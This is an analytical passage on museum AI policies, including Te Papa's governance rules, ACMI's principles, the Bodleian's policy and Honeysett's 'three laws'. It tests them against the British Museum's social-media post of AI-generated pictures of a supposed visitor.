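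Sonia Solicari, director of the Museum of the Home in London, chairs the group. In a November blog post, *AI and Ethics Expert Working Group*, Solicari (2026) asks who benefits from AI, whose knowledge museums value and where human judgement remains essential. Solicari also describes protests outside the Museum of the Home against an AI data centre planned on nearby Brick Lane. The environmental complaint about the four Instagram pictures was slight, but for a museum near a planned data centre, the subject is a local dispute about land and housing.

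### What existing policies require

Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, has some of the most specific published rules. Its *AI Governance Policy* (2025) applies to staff, volunteers, contractors and consultants. A qualified person must review any content that AI has created or modified, and the museum must disclose when and how it uses AI and which tools it uses. The published copy has a blank where the board's approval date should be, so it may be a late draft.

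Te Papa (2025) also gives its staff practical guidelines, dated August of that year. They define a qualified reviewer as someone who knows the subject and understands the museum's style, ethics and cultural protocols. Whoever reviews and signs off the content is responsible for it. For an AI-generated image, the guidelines suggest a credit that names the tool and its version and quotes the prompt, the text description used to make the image.

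The guidelines' rule for when to acknowledge AI is "Generating content yes, spell check no." That is more sensible than the policy itself, which calls for disclosure of "any use of AI". A museum that followed the policy literally would have to label almost everything it wrote, and readers would soon stop noticing the labels.

The guidelines also list generating images of people as an example of possible bias. If AI produces something biased or culturally insensitive, staff should pause, redact it or discard it. Much of the document concerns Māori knowledge, including the risk that AI may separate it from the communities and stories that give it meaning. Critics made a similar complaint about Elly Lin's clothes.

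ACMI's *AI Principles* are much shorter. ACMI, a museum of screen culture in Melbourne, commits itself in five brief statements to using AI only where it adds value, keeping people central, taking care, being open and equipping its staff. The statement on openness is "we are open about how and where AI is used at ACMI". ACMI follows this principle itself, as a note at the end of the page names the AI tools that helped draft it. The principles include no separate rule for images and would give little help to staff who had to judge a doubtful picture quickly.

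The Bodleian Libraries (2026), the University of Oxford's research libraries, adopted an AI policy on 29 September that sets out eight principles and leaves detailed procedures to separate guidance. Two of its commitments are relevant to a case like Elly Lin's. The libraries will consider alternatives to AI that may better achieve the same aim, and they will apply proportionate human review where AI outputs may affect their reputation. A team considering alternatives would have thought of the pictures that real visitors post every day.

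### Honeysett's three laws

The British Museum's post has already become an example in professional advice. Nik Honeysett's essay *The Three Laws of AI Governance*, on the American Alliance of Museums' blog, proposes three ranked rules modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics: do no harm, preserve trust and create value. A use of AI that saves twenty hours has no value if it exposes confidential information, and one that is legal and secure may still be wrong if it damages public trust.

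In the second law, Honeysett argues that whether a museum should disclose its use of AI depends on how much the AI affects authorship, authenticity, interpretation or the institution's authority. Using AI to correct the grammar in a press release needs no notice. The threshold for disclosure should be "particularly low" for scholarship, historical claims, culturally sensitive material and generated or manipulated images. Honeysett cites the British Museum's posts as the example for images.

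Many American museum-goers want more disclosure than Honeysett's approach would give them. The American Alliance of Museums' *AI in Museums and Community Trust* (2026) draws on a national survey of museum-goers. *US survey explores museum visitors' attitudes towards AI*, a summary by the Network of European Museum Organisations (NEMO), reports that nearly half wanted to know every time a museum used AI to generate content. Another 36% thought disclosure particularly important in exhibitions and interpretation. More than 70% did not want AI to write exhibition text at all. The survey covered Americans who already visit museums, so the figures may not hold for the British Museum's followers.

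Honeysett offers a formula for deciding how closely people should supervise a use of AI:

Visibility + Consequence + Reversibility = Level of Human Oversight

The formula's last term should be irreversibility rather than reversibility, because Honeysett's own examples show that more oversight is needed when a mistake is hard to reverse. The formula also has no units, so it is more a checklist than a calculation.

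Honeysett then sorts uses into three levels of risk. At the lowest level, AI may lead on tasks such as formatting and brainstorming, and disclosure is probably unnecessary. The middle level covers translation, substantial drafting and image manipulation. A person reviews and approves the result, and disclosure depends on the context. At the highest level, AI substantially creates something that the public might reasonably assume came from a professional, an artist or "another identifiable human source". A person should lead this work, and the museum should generally disclose the use of AI.

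The levels depend mostly on how much of the work AI did, whereas the formula measures what could go wrong, so the levels don't follow directly from it. A machine-translated safety notice, for example, would be in the middle level although a mistake in it could hurt someone. A museum using both would need to follow the higher result.

### The Elly Lin post under these rules

Suppose that a member of the museum's staff had applied Honeysett's laws on the morning of 27 January, knowing that the woman was AI-generated.

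The first law would probably not have stopped the post, because nobody is known to have put the museum's confidential information into an AI system, and the operator could give permission for the pictures. But Honeysett calls legal compliance "the floor, not the ceiling" and asks museums to consider the people whose culture they represent. A careful employee would have asked a curator about the costumes.

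Each term in the second law's formula can be scored from one to three, with the last measuring how hard a mistake is to undo. An internal meeting summary might score one on each, for a total of three. The post scores three for visibility, because the museum has more than six million followers on its English-language channels. It scores about two for consequence, since the harm to followers was modest but the museum's reputation was at stake, and about two for being hard to undo, since deleting a post doesn't remove screenshots or correct everyone who has seen it. The total is seven out of nine, high enough that somebody senior should approve the post.

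The score depends on the scorer having accurate information. Someone who mistook the pictures for a real visitor's would still have given them three for visibility, but only one each for consequence and difficulty of undoing, for a total of five. In practice, though, nobody who believed that would have scored them, because a visitor's snapshot is not a use of AI.

The post is easier to judge by its level of risk. It belongs in the highest level and needed a disclosure, because followers could reasonably assume that someone had photographed another person in the galleries.

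The third law concerns what the AI is for. Honeysett suggests completing a sentence that names a problem, the people who benefit, the outcome for them and the values the museum must maintain. That sentence is hard to complete for Elly Lin, because an invented visitor did not help anyone see or understand an object. The post therefore fails the third law even with a disclosure, and it would have been more sensible to choose a different picture.

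Te Papa's more practical rules lead to much the same result. Because AI created the pictures, a qualified person who knows about cultural protocols as well as social media must review them. The guidelines single out AI images of people as a possible source of bias. If the reviewer found the East Asian and Mexican dress insensitive, the guidelines would require staff to pause or discard the pictures.

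If the reviewer approved the pictures, the museum would have to disclose the use of AI, ideally with the suggested credit. To write that credit, staff would need to ask Lin's operator for the tool, its version and the prompt. If the operator had requested a woman in Mexican costume beside an Aztec carving, the caption would have to quote that request. Few museums would want to publish that under their own name, so writing the credit would help staff decide whether to post the picture at all.

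The reviewer would then have approved the post, so the museum could have explained to critics how it came to be published.

A credit would not have prevented every complaint. Visitors to the Denver Art Museum complained about its Tibetan collar label, but they were objecting to a decision the museum had made openly, and nobody could accuse it of passing off an invented picture as a real one.

### Rules for what staff share

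These policies mainly cover staff who use AI in their own work. Te Papa's guidelines begin with a table of approved tools, and most of their examples involve an employee typing a request. The British Museum's case was different because the Elly Lin pictures were already made when the museum received them.

Read broadly, Te Papa's guidelines could cover them. The duty to review applies to content "created or modified by AI", whoever created it. Under the guidelines, staff should also consider how others they work with may be using AI, tell external partners about the museum's approach and check their terms. An agency that supplied free pictures in return for a tag would plausibly be a partner, but a stranger whose post staff found under a hashtag probably would not. A busy employee could easily conclude that the rules did not apply to the stranger's post.

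ACMI's promise to be open about AI "used at ACMI" is more ambiguous, because posting an AI image that someone else made is arguably not a use of AI. The Bodleian's commitment to human review is easier to apply. It depends on whether an AI output may affect the libraries, and the policy also informs how they deal with partners and suppliers. Honeysett's highest level applies most clearly to a repost, since it is based on what the public would assume about a picture, and followers assume the same things whether a museum made the picture or found it.

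A museum could close the gap by asking about AI when it requests permission to repost. The answer to "Did you use AI?" would be yes for many ordinary photographs, since phones and editing apps now use AI to sharpen faces and blur backgrounds. It would be better to ask whether the person in the picture was really there and whether AI had added or changed anything important. An operator who lied would then be deceiving the museum directly, and staff could say so if the truth came out.

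Before accepting a gift, curators already ask where it came from and who owned it. Honeysett suggests extending that habit to information, by asking what sources it relies on, whether AI was involved and who reviewed it. A visitor's snapshot doesn't need as much scrutiny as a bronze, but asking a question or two about it would take the museum very little effort.

### AI pictures on gallery walls

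AI images have also appeared inside British museums. In October 2025, the artist Elias Marrow hung an AI-generated print in a Cardiff museum without permission. No AI policy could have prevented this, because nobody on the staff chose the print, but better security or a guard who knew what belonged on the wall might have. The Cardiff museum could truthfully say that the print was not its own, whereas the British Museum's staff had chosen to publish its post.

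The National Portrait Gallery in London, by contrast, invited AI images into the gallery with its 2026 commission from the artist Es Devlin. By Honeysett's standard, such a work still needs a disclosure, because AI's part in a portrait affects what visitors think they are looking at. But a gallery that commissions a work knows who is making it and, before any picture exists, can ask how the artist will use AI, agree on what to tell visitors on the label and decide whether it is prepared to defend the result. Visitors who dislike the work can direct their objections to a named artist and the gallery that chose her.
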